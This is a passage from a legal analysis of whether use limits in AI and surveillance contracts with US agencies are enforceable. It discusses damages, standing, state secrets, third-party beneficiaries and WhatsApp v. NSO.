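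The $200 million doesn't affect what the supplier can recover, because it is only the most the agency may spend under the agreement. The agency hasn't promised to spend it all or to pay that amount after a breach. The supplier might recover the cost of investigating, say $5,000 in staff time, if it can show that the breach made the work necessary. It would have great difficulty recovering profits lost because customers left in disgust, since courts reject claims for profits that are remote or speculative. To bring any claim, the supplier would also have to find out about the search.

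A supplier that cannot prove a loss may have no case. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court agreed that Congress had broken the government's promise to repay a bond in gold, but the bondholder got nothing because he could not show that he was worse off. The Court also said that the Court of Claims could not hear a suit for nominal damages alone, meaning a token sum for a breach that caused no loss.

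Congress dealt with the same problem in surveillance law by setting minimum amounts, because a person whose messages someone has read may also struggle to prove a financial loss. The amounts and the government's immunity vary by statute:

| Legal basis | Minimum for one person | Can she recover it from the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act or Wiretap Act, through section 2712 of the federal criminal code | $10,000 | Yes, if the violation was wilful and she first claims from the agency |
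| FISA, section 1810 | $10,000 for an American, or $1,000 a day if that is more | No, according to the federal appeals court in San Francisco |
| Fourth Amendment | None | No; suits for damages against individual officers rarely succeed |
| Purchase of her data from a broker | None | No federal statute gives her a claim for the purchase |

In the example, the woman could claim at least $10,000 under the Stored Communications Act, plus costs, if she found out and could prove that the agency acted wilfully. The supplier could claim perhaps $5,000, or possibly nothing. If the agency searched the messages of a million people, the statutory minimum would total $10 billion, while the supplier's usage fees would grow.

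Government immunity can bar statutory damages entirely. An Islamic charity and its lawyers sued over government surveillance of their calls, and a trial judge awarded two of the lawyers $20,400 each under section 1810, which then set a rate of $100 a day. In 2012 the appeals court in San Francisco reversed the award in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Obama*. It held that Congress had allowed such suits against the people who conduct the surveillance but had not waived the government's own immunity.

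A contract could follow Congress's method and set a fixed sum for each forbidden search. Courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure. Agencies have little room to agree to one, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not provided, and they would be doing that if they agreed to uncapped payments for future breaches. A capped sum might be lawful, but none of the published clauses contains one.

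### When the customer is a private firm

Suppose a private employer, having made the same promise, intercepts its employees' personal messages and has the system analyse them. The firm has no sovereign immunity. Each employee could seek at least $10,000 under the Wiretap Act, though judges have some discretion over the award, and regulators and state attorneys general could act as well. The supplier is also better placed than it would be against an agency:

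| | Ordinary federal contract | Other transaction | Private customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a dispute first | The agency's contracting officer | Whoever the agreement names | A court or arbitrator |
| May the supplier stop during the dispute? | Usually not | If the agreement allows it | Usually, after a serious breach |
| Can a court order the customer to stop? | Almost never | Almost never | Sometimes |
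| May the customer leave at will? | Yes | If the agreement allows it | If the agreement allows it |

The lack of a measurable loss defeats a supplier's claim against the government, but it can help the supplier get an injunction against a private firm. Courts grant injunctions when money would not be an adequate remedy, and a supplier can argue that no sum would repair the damage to its reputation from its system being used to spy on people. It would still have to persuade the judge that the harm is real and likely to continue. In practice, it would more often suspend the customer's account than sue.

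Contracts between companies also commonly include an indemnity, a promise to repay the other side's losses if outsiders sue. This makes a clause that duplicates the law considerably more valuable. If 1,000 employees claim $10,000 each, their lawyers may sue the supplier as well as the employer for the $10 million total. The supplier can cite the clause as evidence that it forbade the use, and demand that the employer pay the supplier's legal bills and any settlement, which are losses it can prove. An open-ended indemnity from a federal agency would generally be unenforceable, again because of the Anti-Deficiency Act.

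### When the government wants the promise

In January 2025, a year before the dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered agencies to add clauses to their contracts that duplicate existing law. Executive Order 14173 requires every federal contractor and grant recipient to certify that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion programme that violates federal anti-discrimination law, and to agree that compliance with that law is "material to the government's payment decisions". Contractors already had to obey that law, so the order changes what can happen to a contractor that breaks it.

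The change comes from the False Claims Act, a statute from the Civil War that punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The theory works in steps:

1. The contractor certifies that it complies with anti-discrimination law.
2. It sends invoices, and each one is a claim for payment.
3. If it knows that it is breaking the law, the certification is false, and the invoices that depend on it may be false claims.
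4. The government can sue for three times its loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each claim. A private whistleblower can also sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the proceeds.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law against discrimination at work, lets a victim recover lost pay but caps other damages at $300,000, even against the largest employers. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that received $10 million through a false certification might owe as much as $30 million before penalties, if a court treated the whole payment as the government's loss. The False Claims Act also applies to other transactions (Perkins Coie, 2019), so an AI supplier cannot avoid this liability by choosing that form of agreement.

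A contract term that labels a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether compliance is material, but does not settle the matter. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic that employed unlicensed and unsupervised staff while billing a public health programme. The Supreme Court allowed a False Claims Act suit over a provider's silence about such violations, but described the test of materiality as demanding. A false statement is material only if it would be likely to affect the decision to pay. If the government regularly pays in full when it knows that contractors violate a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material.

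The label in the executive order helps the government, but a contractor can ask how often agencies withheld payment from companies they knew had discriminated. It can also argue that it didn't know its claim was false. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on what a reasonable person might have thought the law meant. A company that honestly believed a mentoring scheme was lawful therefore has a defence even if a court later disagrees, but one that suspected it was illegal and carried on may not.

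Challenges to the certification have had mixed results. A federal judge in Maryland blocked it in February 2025 on free speech grounds, but the federal appeals court for the region suspended that order within weeks and set it aside in February 2026. The appeals judges reasoned that the certification, on its face, only requires recipients to obey existing law, which nobody has a constitutional right to break. They left room for challenges to the way the government applies it. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago stopped the Department of Labor from imposing the certification on a non-profit that trains women for the building trades, partly because the government would not explain which programmes it considered illegal. The Justice Department has made it a priority to use the False Claims Act against recipients of federal money that violate civil rights laws, under an initiative that Todd Blanche,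 then the deputy attorney general, announced in May 2025.

The administration evidently sees value in a company's promise to obey the law. It wanted the promise because the False Claims Act attaches large penalties to breaking it and lets whistleblowers inside the company enforce it. If an agency falsely promises a supplier that it will respect FISA, the supplier has no equivalent statute to protect it, and an agency employee who reveals the breach earns no share of any award.

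The contractors' complaint also resembles the Department's complaint about Anthropic. The organisations that sued claimed no right to discriminate, but feared that the government would treat lawful programmes as illegal, forcing them to abandon those programmes or risk ruinous litigation over a disputed point of law. Emil Michael and Palmer Luckey raised the same worry about a supplier interpreting a clause. The contractors have more to fear, because the government can sue them for triple damages if it interprets the clause against them, while a supplier that interprets a use limit against the Department can seldom prove a loss of more than a few thousand dollars.

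## Who can go to court

The contractors who challenged the anti-discrimination certification feared lawsuits from the Justice Department and from their own employees. An agency that secretly breaks surveillance law faces much less legal risk, because hardly anyone can get a case against it heard. A contractual limit on use might change that, because the supplier can sue as a party to the contract and the people the limit protects might sue as third-party beneficiaries. These lawsuits would matter most where the statute creates no private right of action or where nobody can show the injury required for standing.

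### People who suspect surveillance

On the day in July 2008 that Section 702 became law, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations asked a federal court to strike it down. Their work involved confidential calls and emails with people abroad whom they thought the government was watching. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, the Supreme Court (2013) held by five votes to four that they had no standing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and he listed five things that would have to happen before the new law harmed the plaintiffs:

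1. The government decides to target their foreign contacts.
2. It uses Section 702 to do so and not some other power.
3. The FISA court approves the surveillance procedures.
4. The government succeeds in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. The plaintiffs are taking part in the conversations it intercepts.

The plaintiffs could only guess at each of these. Because of the second, even people who could prove that an agency was about to intercept their calls would lose unless they also knew which legal power it would use. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the interception was as likely as most future events that people predict by common sense.

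The plaintiffs also pointed to the money and effort they had spent avoiding surveillance. Alito answered that people cannot "manufacture standing" by harming themselves over a fear. At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was listening to the plaintiffs. The majority objected that a terrorist could then sue to find out whether he was a target, because the judge's decision to dismiss the case or let it continue would reveal the answer.

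Alito denied that the ruling put Section 702 beyond review. The FISA court examines the government's procedures, a defendant can challenge surveillance evidence that prosecutors use against him, and a communications company can contest an order to assist. But a defendant can challenge surveillance only if he knows about it. The ACLU told the D.C. Circuit that the government often doesn't notify people, even when it uses the resulting evidence to prosecute them. Investigators sometimes use "parallel construction", in which they rebuild the trail of evidence from other sources to hide how a case began.

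These dismissals affect the law as well as the plaintiffs. The executive branch has long argued that the president has inherent power to authorise foreign intelligence surveillance. According to a guest post on Astral Codex Ten, courts have mostly refused standing to people who wanted to test that argument, and as a result it has become the government's standard legal justification.

### Official proof, and why it may not be enough

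The ACLU did get a ruling on the telephone records programme, because a leak gave it the proof that the Amnesty plaintiffs had lacked. On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret order that required Verizon's business division to hand over its customers' call records every day. The ACLU and its New York affiliate, both current or recent customers of that division, sued six days later.

In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the government argued that the plaintiffs had no injury because they could not show that any official had looked at their records. The Second Circuit replied that the government's own orders proved the collection, and that taking and keeping the records was injury enough. It added that the NSA's computers searched every record in the database each time an analyst ran a query. A machine's search might intrude less than a person's, the court wrote, but it did not deprive the plaintiffs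 of standing.

The Second Circuit's reasoning would help people whose data an agency gives to an AI system. If the system reads a whole city's records and shows an analyst ten names, everyone in the city has an injury under that reasoning, even though no person read most of the records. In *Standing in the 2nd Circuit Bulk Metadata Case* (Dorf on Law, 2015), Michael Dorf welcomed the ruling but would have bet that a majority of the Supreme Court would disagree. The justices never reviewed the case.

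The plaintiff must still prove that the data includes their own. The Second Circuit had earlier dismissed a suit over financial records that the Treasury obtained from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, because the company that sued, Amidax, could not show that its records were among them. A phone owner who suspects that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought their location history has the same problem.

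Even proof of injury may not be enough. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued over the NSA's monitoring of the cables that carry internet traffic in and out of the United States. It argued as follows:

1. Wikimedia's communications cross every one of those links.
2. The NSA monitors at least one of them.
3. To find its targets' messages reliably, the NSA must copy all the text-based traffic on a link that it monitors.

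In *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021), Wikimedia argued in three steps that the agency had copied its communications: they crossed every circuit carrying international internet traffic, the agency monitored at least one such circuit, and it copied everything on the circuits it monitored. The government did not dispute the first step, and the Director of National Intelligence had confirmed the second. For the third, Wikimedia relied on a concession by the government in a declassified FISA court opinion from 2011. A majority of the Fourth Circuit panel found this evidence strong enough for a trial on standing, but the court dismissed the case because of the state secrets privilege.

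The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. The head of the department concerned must personally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether the danger is real. If so, neither side may use the evidence, and the judge may not consult it privately to decide the case.

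The Fourth Circuit held that this lawsuit, unlike many others, could not continue without the secret evidence, since any answer to the claim that the NSA copied everything would reveal how and where the programme worked. It refused to allow a trial in which only Wikimedia could present evidence. Judge Diana Motz disagreed because she thought a judge could examine the NSA's possible defences in private. The Fourth Circuit also rejected Wikimedia's argument that FISA, which provides for private review by a judge in some cases, overrides the privilege. The Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about FISA in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022).

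The ACLU says the government routinely contests standing first, then claims the privilege if the plaintiffs establish standing with public evidence. The government did not claim the privilege in *ACLU v. Clapper*, where it had already acknowledged the programme. But officials choose when to claim it, so even people with good evidence cannot count on a ruling.

### What a supplier would have to know

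A supplier that sues on its contract avoids several of these obstacles. It doesn't have to show whose messages the agency searched, only that the agency used the system in a way it had promised not to. If the contract's prohibition is freestanding, it doesn't matter which legal power the agency relied on. The supplier also needs no private right of action from Congress, because contract law gives it a claim. The best reason to think that a duplicating clause widens access to court is that, in principle, it could let a judge hear a case about a FISA violation that no victim can prove.

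A supplier can sue only if it learns of the breach, and on a classified network it may know no more than the plaintiffs in *Amnesty* did. Anthropic could not see how officials used Claude, and the Department treated its question about the Maduro operation as a threat. OpenAI says its cleared staff are "in the loop", but a national security lawyer consulted for a guest post on Astral Codex Ten doubted that the Department would involve them meaningfully in sensitive work. The post also raises the question of whether OpenAI has any recourse if it thinks a use is unlawful and the Department disagrees.

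Even if a cleared employee sees the forbidden use, the employee can't describe it to uncleared colleagues or lawyers, and the company can't put it in a public complaint. If the government claims the state secrets privilege, the employee's evidence is as useless in court as Wikimedia's would have been. The supplier could then be left without a remedy, as the Supreme Court left the contractors in the stealth aircraft case.

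An older rule may end the suit sooner. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), an estate sued for the unpaid wages of a man who said President Lincoln had hired him to spy on the Confederacy. The Supreme Court refused to hear the claim, and judges still dismiss, without looking at any evidence, suits to enforce secret espionage contracts. The Department announced its AI agreements in press releases, so *Totten* probably does not bar every claim under them. A classified order for one intelligence task looks much closer to the spy's contract. The supplier is therefore most likely to get a hearing over the least secret uses, which outsiders are also most likely to discover.

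Secrecy also makes it harder for the supplier to show a loss. Customers who don't know that a model has helped an agency spy on Americans have no reason to leave, so until the breach becomes public the supplier may only be able to claim for its staff's time. A leak could give the supplier evidence and drive customers away, but it might also give the victims standing, as the leaked Verizon order did for the ACLU.

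The clause adds most when a leak reveals the use but not the people affected. A leaked memo might show that an agency had used the system to profile the residents of an unnamed American city. No resident could prove that the city was theirs, but the supplier would not need to know which city it was to sue under the clause.

### Why a repeated statute gives the public no claim

If the supplier cannot or will not sue, the people under surveillance might try to enforce the contract themselves. They could do so as third-party beneficiaries only if the parties intended the promise to benefit them, not if it merely happens to help them. A ban on mass surveillance helps Americans, and OpenAI's published wording names "U.S. persons and nationals", but the ban's purpose might instead be to protect the supplier's reputation.

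Federal courts have disagreed about how easily outsiders can qualify to sue under government contracts. According to the Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco allowed any intended beneficiary to sue, while the Second Circuit in New York applied no presumption in favour of such suits and the Federal Circuit had rejected one.

*Astra* created a more serious obstacle for clauses that duplicate existing law. A 1992 statute limits the prices that drug companies may charge clinics and hospitals that serve poor patients. The standard agreement that companies sign with the federal health department to join the programme repeats this limit. Santa Clara County in California, which ran several of these clinics, sued Astra and eight other companies for overcharging. The county conceded that the statute gave the clinics no right to sue, but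 argued that the companies had made their promise for the benefit of the clinics, which the agreements named as recipients of the discounts.

All eight justices who took part ruled against the county. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the agreements only recorded the companies' promise to obey the statute, so the statutory and contractual duties were "one and the same". Letting clinics sue on the agreements, she reasoned, would defeat Congress's decision not to let them sue under the statute. The law firm Wiley, in *Supreme Court Ruling on Medicaid Suits Limits Third Party Beneficiary Liability*, read the decision as limiting suits by third parties under federal contracts in general.

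A clause that repeats surveillance law would probably not help someone who was illegally surveilled to sue. Suppose an agency promises a supplier that it will comply with FISA, then illegally intercepts a woman's calls and has the supplier's system analyse them. After *Al-Haramain*, she can't count on damages from the government under FISA. If she sued as a beneficiary of the contract, a judge following *Astra* would probably treat her claim as the same FISA claim under another name. Congress does allow some suits against the government, such as for some wilful violations, but she would have to claim from the agency first. A contract suit would let her skip that step, which gives the judge another reason to dismiss it.

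She could point to two differences. The drug companies signed a form with no negotiable terms, whereas a supplier may have bargained over its use limit for months. The justices also wanted to keep enforcement with the health department, because thousands of clinics might otherwise bring conflicting suits against the companies. Here the agency that broke the promise would also be the one enforcing it, so the argument for leaving enforcement to the government is much weaker.

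Another part of Ginsburg's reasoning would help the government. Congress had barred the health department from disclosing the companies' price data, and she doubted it would have done so if it had expected clinics to sue. A judge could draw the same inference from the secrecy of surveillance orders. The Second Circuit refused to in *ACLU v. Clapper*, holding that Congress had not meant to stop people from suing if they happened to learn of an order. But the ACLU relied on a general statute that lets people challenge unlawful agency action. Courts presume that Congress wants such challenges to be possible, and they make no similar presumption in favour of third-party beneficiaries.

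Despite *Astra*, the public might be able to sue over a contractual prohibition that goes beyond existing law. Ginsburg noted that the county had not accused the companies of breaking any "independent substantive obligation" found only in the agreements. A promise not to build profiles of Americans from purchased data would be such an obligation, since no federal statute clearly forbids the practice. If the clause bans interceptions that FISA already forbids, putting the ban in new words may not help much, because a judge could still find that the two duties are the same.

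Even an independent promise must satisfy the test of intent, which courts apply more strictly to government contracts. The safest way to meet it would be an express term allowing any American to sue if the agency searches their records in breach of the limit. In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether an agency may authorise such suits, and said it could not infer permission from a contract that merely incorporates a statute. An agency that resisted letting one private party judge its conduct would be very unlikely to let millions of people sue. Suppliers would also have reasons to refuse, and commercial lawyers commonly add a term that only the parties may enforce the contract. None of the published AI clauses gives outsiders a right to sue, and anyone who had that right would still have to prove that the agency had searched their own records.

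### Two companies that refused

Communications companies provide better evidence of what a private firm can do when it stands between an agency and the public. In autumn 2001 the NSA asked the telephone company Qwest for its customers' call records without a warrant or FISA court approval, according to a statement by a lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio (Associated Press, 2006). Qwest had 15 million customers. JURIST's *Qwest cites privacy law basis for refusing NSA access to phone data* (2006) reported that Nacchio concluded that handing over the records would violate the privacy requirements of the Telecommunications Act and told his staff to refuse.

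Qwest's lawyers suggested that the NSA take its request to the FISA court. The agency refused because the court "might not agree with them", according to an unnamed source in a USA Today story reprinted by Spam Daily News. It also declined to get a letter of authorisation from the Attorney General. The requests continued until Nacchio left the company in June 2002, Shrader reported for the Associated Press. This account depends on Nacchio's lawyer and anonymous sources, but if it is accurate, Qwest acted on its own reading of the law without going to court.

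USA Today's *NSA has massive database of Americans' phone calls* (2006) reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth supplied their records to the NSA. Democracy Now!'s *Telecom Companies Helped NSA Spy on Millions of US Citizens*, which summarised the newspaper's report, described all three as "under contract" with the agency. Verizon and BellSouth denied this, and USA Today said weeks later that it could not confirm their contracts. Any such contracts would have served to get the data to the NSA, not to limit how the agency used it.

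In 2007 the government sent Yahoo directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702, that required it to help with surveillance of targets abroad. Yahoo refused and fought them in court, arguing mainly that they violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. On 25 April 2008 the FISA court ordered Yahoo to comply, according to the *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence*, and Yahoo appealed to a higher secret court.

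In *In re Directives*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review explained that Congress can relax the usual rule against suing over other people's rights, and had done so. The statute at issue let a company that received a directive "challenge the legality of that directive", without limiting the grounds. The burden of carrying out the surveillance was an injury to Yahoo itself, so Yahoo could argue that the directives violated its customers' rights.

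Yahoo then lost on the merits in August 2008. The judges held that the government needs no warrant for national security surveillance of foreign powers and their agents abroad. They found the government's safeguards reasonable, although Yahoo had not seen all of them, and presumed that officials do their duty properly. The government also filed briefs that only the judges could read.

Yahoo began to comply in May, before it had lost its appeal. It did so under threat of contempt, after the government had threatened fines of $250,000 a day, its general counsel later told reporters, according to PBS. With the court's permission, the government then showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over*. Five years later, in *Amnesty*, the Supreme Court cited Yahoo's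 challenge, without naming the company, as evidence that Section 702 was open to review.

### Immunity for the companies that agreed

Customers who could not sue the NSA tried suing the telephone companies instead. After the press disclosed the warrantless programme, they brought dozens of suits under federal privacy statutes, and in 2006 a judge in San Francisco let the leading case, against AT&T, proceed despite a claim of state secrets. In the 2008 act that created Section 702, Congress required judges to dismiss a suit over a company's help if the Attorney General certified one of several facts. These included that the company had not helped, or that it had helped after officials assured it in writing that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. The judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and the appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

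A company qualified for immunity because officials had told it that the programme was lawful, whether or not the officials were right. Those that had accepted the government's reading of FISA therefore lost nothing by it, which gave companies less reason to interpret the law themselves. The immunity also covered every kind of civil suit, so a customer could not avoid it by suing over a broken privacy promise in the company's terms.

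The Second Circuit thought that telephone companies had little reason to challenge government demands. They did not want to antagonise the government, and the law on business records protected them from liability if they obeyed. The judges wrote that the companies' main concern would be the cost of complying, and that only the customers had a direct interest in the privacy of their records.

| Company | What it had by statute | What it had by contract |
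|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001–2002 | A duty to protect customers' records, which it gave as its reason to refuse | No agreement to supply the records |
| Yahoo, 2007–2008 | A right to challenge the directives, including on its customers' behalf | Nothing it could use against the directives |
| Companies that cooperated after 2001 | Immunity from customers' suits, from 2008 | In some reports, agreements to supply records |
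| An AI supplier to the Department | No right to challenge how the Department uses its system | Whatever use limits and dispute process it negotiated |

An agency's promise to comply with the Fourth Amendment could give an AI supplier part of what Congress gave Yahoo, because a claim for breach of that promise would depend on whether the agency had violated other people's rights. *Astra* does not bar such a claim, since it concerned outsiders to a contract and the supplier is a party. But no court has yet decided such a claim under an AI contract, and the supplier would not have the secret court where Yahoo's lawyers could at least argue about classified directives.

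The supplier would also have less practical power than Qwest or Yahoo. The government needed customer data that those companies controlled, so each could make it wait by refusing. Anthropic had already delivered its model, and the Department supplied the data. A supplier that hosts its own system can refuse a request as Yahoo did, but Congress has not given suppliers a special court in which to defend a refusal if the agency objects.

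## How duplicating terms have fared when enforced

Courts have not yet tested limits on AI use, but they have ruled on many claims by technology companies that private firms broke the companies' terms of service. Some of those terms forbade conduct that a statute also forbade. Companies can also enforce their terms without going to court by closing a customer's account, as technology companies have done to a military intelligence unit and to a firm that sold monitoring tools to the police.

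### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

In May 2019 the Israeli company NSO Group used WhatsApp to attack about 1,400 phones with Pegasus, spyware that it sells to governments. Pegasus can read a phone's messages, follow its location and switch on its microphone. To deliver it, NSO built a modified WhatsApp app that used WhatsApp's servers to send files the ordinary app could not. WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO that October.

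Judge Phyllis Hamilton dismissed one of the four claims, interference with property, at an early stage. The other three alleged violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its California equivalent, and breach of WhatsApp's terms of service. The terms barred users from reverse engineering the app (taking it apart to learn how it works), sending harmful code, collecting information about other users, gaining unauthorised access, and using WhatsApp for illegal purposes. Most of these terms at least partly duplicate the hacking laws, but the ban on reverse engineering does not.

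In *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024), Judge Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for WhatsApp on all three claims without a trial.

The federal claim depended on what it means to "exceed authorized access" to a computer and thereby obtain information. NSO argued that Pegasus took its information from people's phones, not from WhatsApp's servers, so NSO had not exceeded its authorized access to the servers. Hamilton found that she did not need to decide how the statute applies to the phones, because NSO's software had to learn each phone's operating system and memory layout through WhatsApp's servers before it could install Pegasus. The servers would never have given an ordinary user that information. NSO had also redesigned Pegasus after WhatsApp fixed the weakness, which proved intent.

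California's act applied only if a computer in that state had been accessed. The evidence showed that NSO's code had passed through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times, but not how the software selected those servers. NSO had made its source code available only to Israeli citizens in Israel. Hamilton sanctioned NSO for this restriction by treating its use of the Californian servers as deliberate.

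The contract claim did not depend on a theory of authorised access or on where a server was located. NSO said there was no proof that it had accepted the terms. Hamilton answered that nobody can open a WhatsApp account without accepting them, and that NSO had refused to identify the phones it used. NSO also argued that words such as "illegal" and "harmful" were too vague, and that WhatsApp had given up these terms by never enforcing them against anyone else. She rejected both arguments, but she barely relied on the clauses that duplicated the hacking laws, and the only breach she explained in detail was reverse engineering. She reasoned that NSO must have taken the app apart to build its own version, and that it had no plausible account of how it got the app without agreeing to the terms.

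### Which claim earned which relief

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp and Meta the full $444,719 they had asked for, or about $318 for each phone. According to their law firm, Davis Polk, the money covered the cost of their employees' response to the attacks. Hamilton had already held that such costs were enough to support the contract claim. An AI supplier could hope to prove the same kind of loss against an agency, but even an attack on this scale caused less than half a million dollars of it.

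The jury added $167,254,000 in punitive damages because it found "malice, oppression, or fraud" in the violation of California's hacking act, according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*. The contract claim could not have supported that award, since California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone.

In October 2025, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive award against NSO to nine times the compensatory award (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial*, 2025). The Constitution limits punitive awards, and a higher ratio would have required her to find NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". She thought courts had seen too few cases of unlawful electronic surveillance in the smartphone era to support that finding.

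The same order granted WhatsApp a permanent injunction. Hamilton wrote that she relied only on the two hacking acts in issuing it, but she used the breach of contract to decide its scope. The federal act does not expressly cover reverse engineering, but she banned it too because NSO's breach of the term against it showed her what kind of future harm to prevent. She also barred NSO from opening WhatsApp accounts. Opening one is legal, but NSO had used accounts as a step towards illegal acts.

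WhatsApp's draft injunction included a ban on using its platform "for illegal purposes". Judge Hamilton struck it out as "essentially circular" because it only required NSO to comply with the law. Her decision is the clearest judicial support for the redundancy view in any of these cases. But she kept the prohibitions that named specific conduct, whether or not that conduct was already illegal.

| Relief | Legal basis | What the contract contributed |
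|---|---|---|
| Finding of liability, December 2024 | Both hacking acts and the contract | A separate route to liability, mainly through the ban on reverse engineering |
| $444,719 in compensatory damages | The cost of staff time, a loss common to the claims | A second legal basis for the same money |
| $4,002,471 in punitive damages, cut from $167,254,000 | California's hacking act | Nothing |
| Permanent injunction | Both hacking acts | A reason to include reverse engineering |

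Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025) reported the final injunction in November. The injunction does not bind NSO's government customers, who were not parties to the case. NSO had warned Hamilton before her ruling that an injunction could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), and it appealed in November. In December Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal because she saw no strong chance that NSO would overturn the finding of liability (MLex, *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware*, 2025). NSO is asking the Ninth Circuit to reverse her on liability, the injunction and damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*). The parties were still filing briefs in the summer of 2026.

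The appeal could make the contract claim matter more than it has so far. If the Ninth Circuit accepts NSO's reading of the hacking acts, the contract could still support the $444,719. The punitive damages and the injunction would be overturned, though Hamilton could issue a new injunction to enforce the terms. She noted in passing that some courts grant such injunctions to save a company from filing "lawsuit after lawsuit".

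WhatsApp also had less trouble finding a court to hear its case than the people whose phones Pegasus attacked. By the end of 2024, other judges had dismissed suits against NSO by an Italian living in the Caribbean, by journalists at a Salvadoran newspaper, and by the widow of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. They held that the cases did not belong in their courts, though an appeals court revived the journalists' case in 2025. Hamilton thought the main difference was that WhatsApp and Meta were American residents of her district. An intermediary can therefore be a useful plaintiff. But the hacking acts already let WhatsApp sue, because they give a claim to the owner of a computer, and surveillance law gives an AI supplier no similar claim.

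### Proving a breach without revealing how you found it

On 8 June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying WhatsApp had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). The evidence was a declaration by one Meta investigator, who attributed 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO based on registration patterns, device information and connections to servers NSO was known to control. He did not explain how he had matched them, because WhatsApp feared the details would help spyware makers avoid detection.

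Hamilton refused on 16 October to hold NSO in contempt. As Rijo (2026) notes in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, she found only that WhatsApp had not proved a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", not that NSO had obeyed the injunction. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it disclosed. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now objected that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern about disclosure.

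An AI supplier would face the same choice, because its evidence of a forbidden use would come largely from its classifiers and logs, and a judge would want to know how they work. But WhatsApp could block the malicious links without anyone's permission, and Hamilton had written that the company was free to withdraw access from any user.

### Where the contract and the statute come apart

WhatsApp won on every surviving claim, so its case does not show what the contract can do alone. Three other disputes show this better, because in each the law and the terms of use led to different results.

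Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database only for police work, and prosecutors charged him with exceeding his authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction 6–3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them, not by using open parts for a bad purpose. A broader reading, she wrote, would criminalise a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as sending a personal email from a work computer.

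Breaking a purpose limit on a system that the user may enter is therefore not normally a federal crime. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges merely for violating a website's terms of service. But the Court left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can close off part of a computer. An analyst who is entitled to use a supplier's AI model has probably not hacked anything by asking it to profile Americans, even if the contract forbids the request.

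A company can sometimes make continued access a violation of the federal hacking law by withdrawing permission altogether. Power Ventures, a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, kept taking data from Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that breaking the terms of use was not enough for liability under the law, but that continuing after Facebook's letter was. Withdrawing permission would rarely help against the US government, because the law exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative and intelligence work by American agencies. The supplier would again have to argue over who decides what is lawful.

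In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the contract forbade conduct that the federal hacking law probably did not. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn demanded in May 2017 that it stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law at a preliminary stage, reasoning that a page open to anyone with a browser has no access restriction to bypass. Later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles automatically and by paying contractors who used fake accounts.

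The case then settled. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on copying LinkedIn's data, and conceded that the hacking acts covered its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. LinkedIn had succeeded in enforcing its contract, but it took five and a half years, and hiQ had little left to lose because its business had collapsed long before the settlement.

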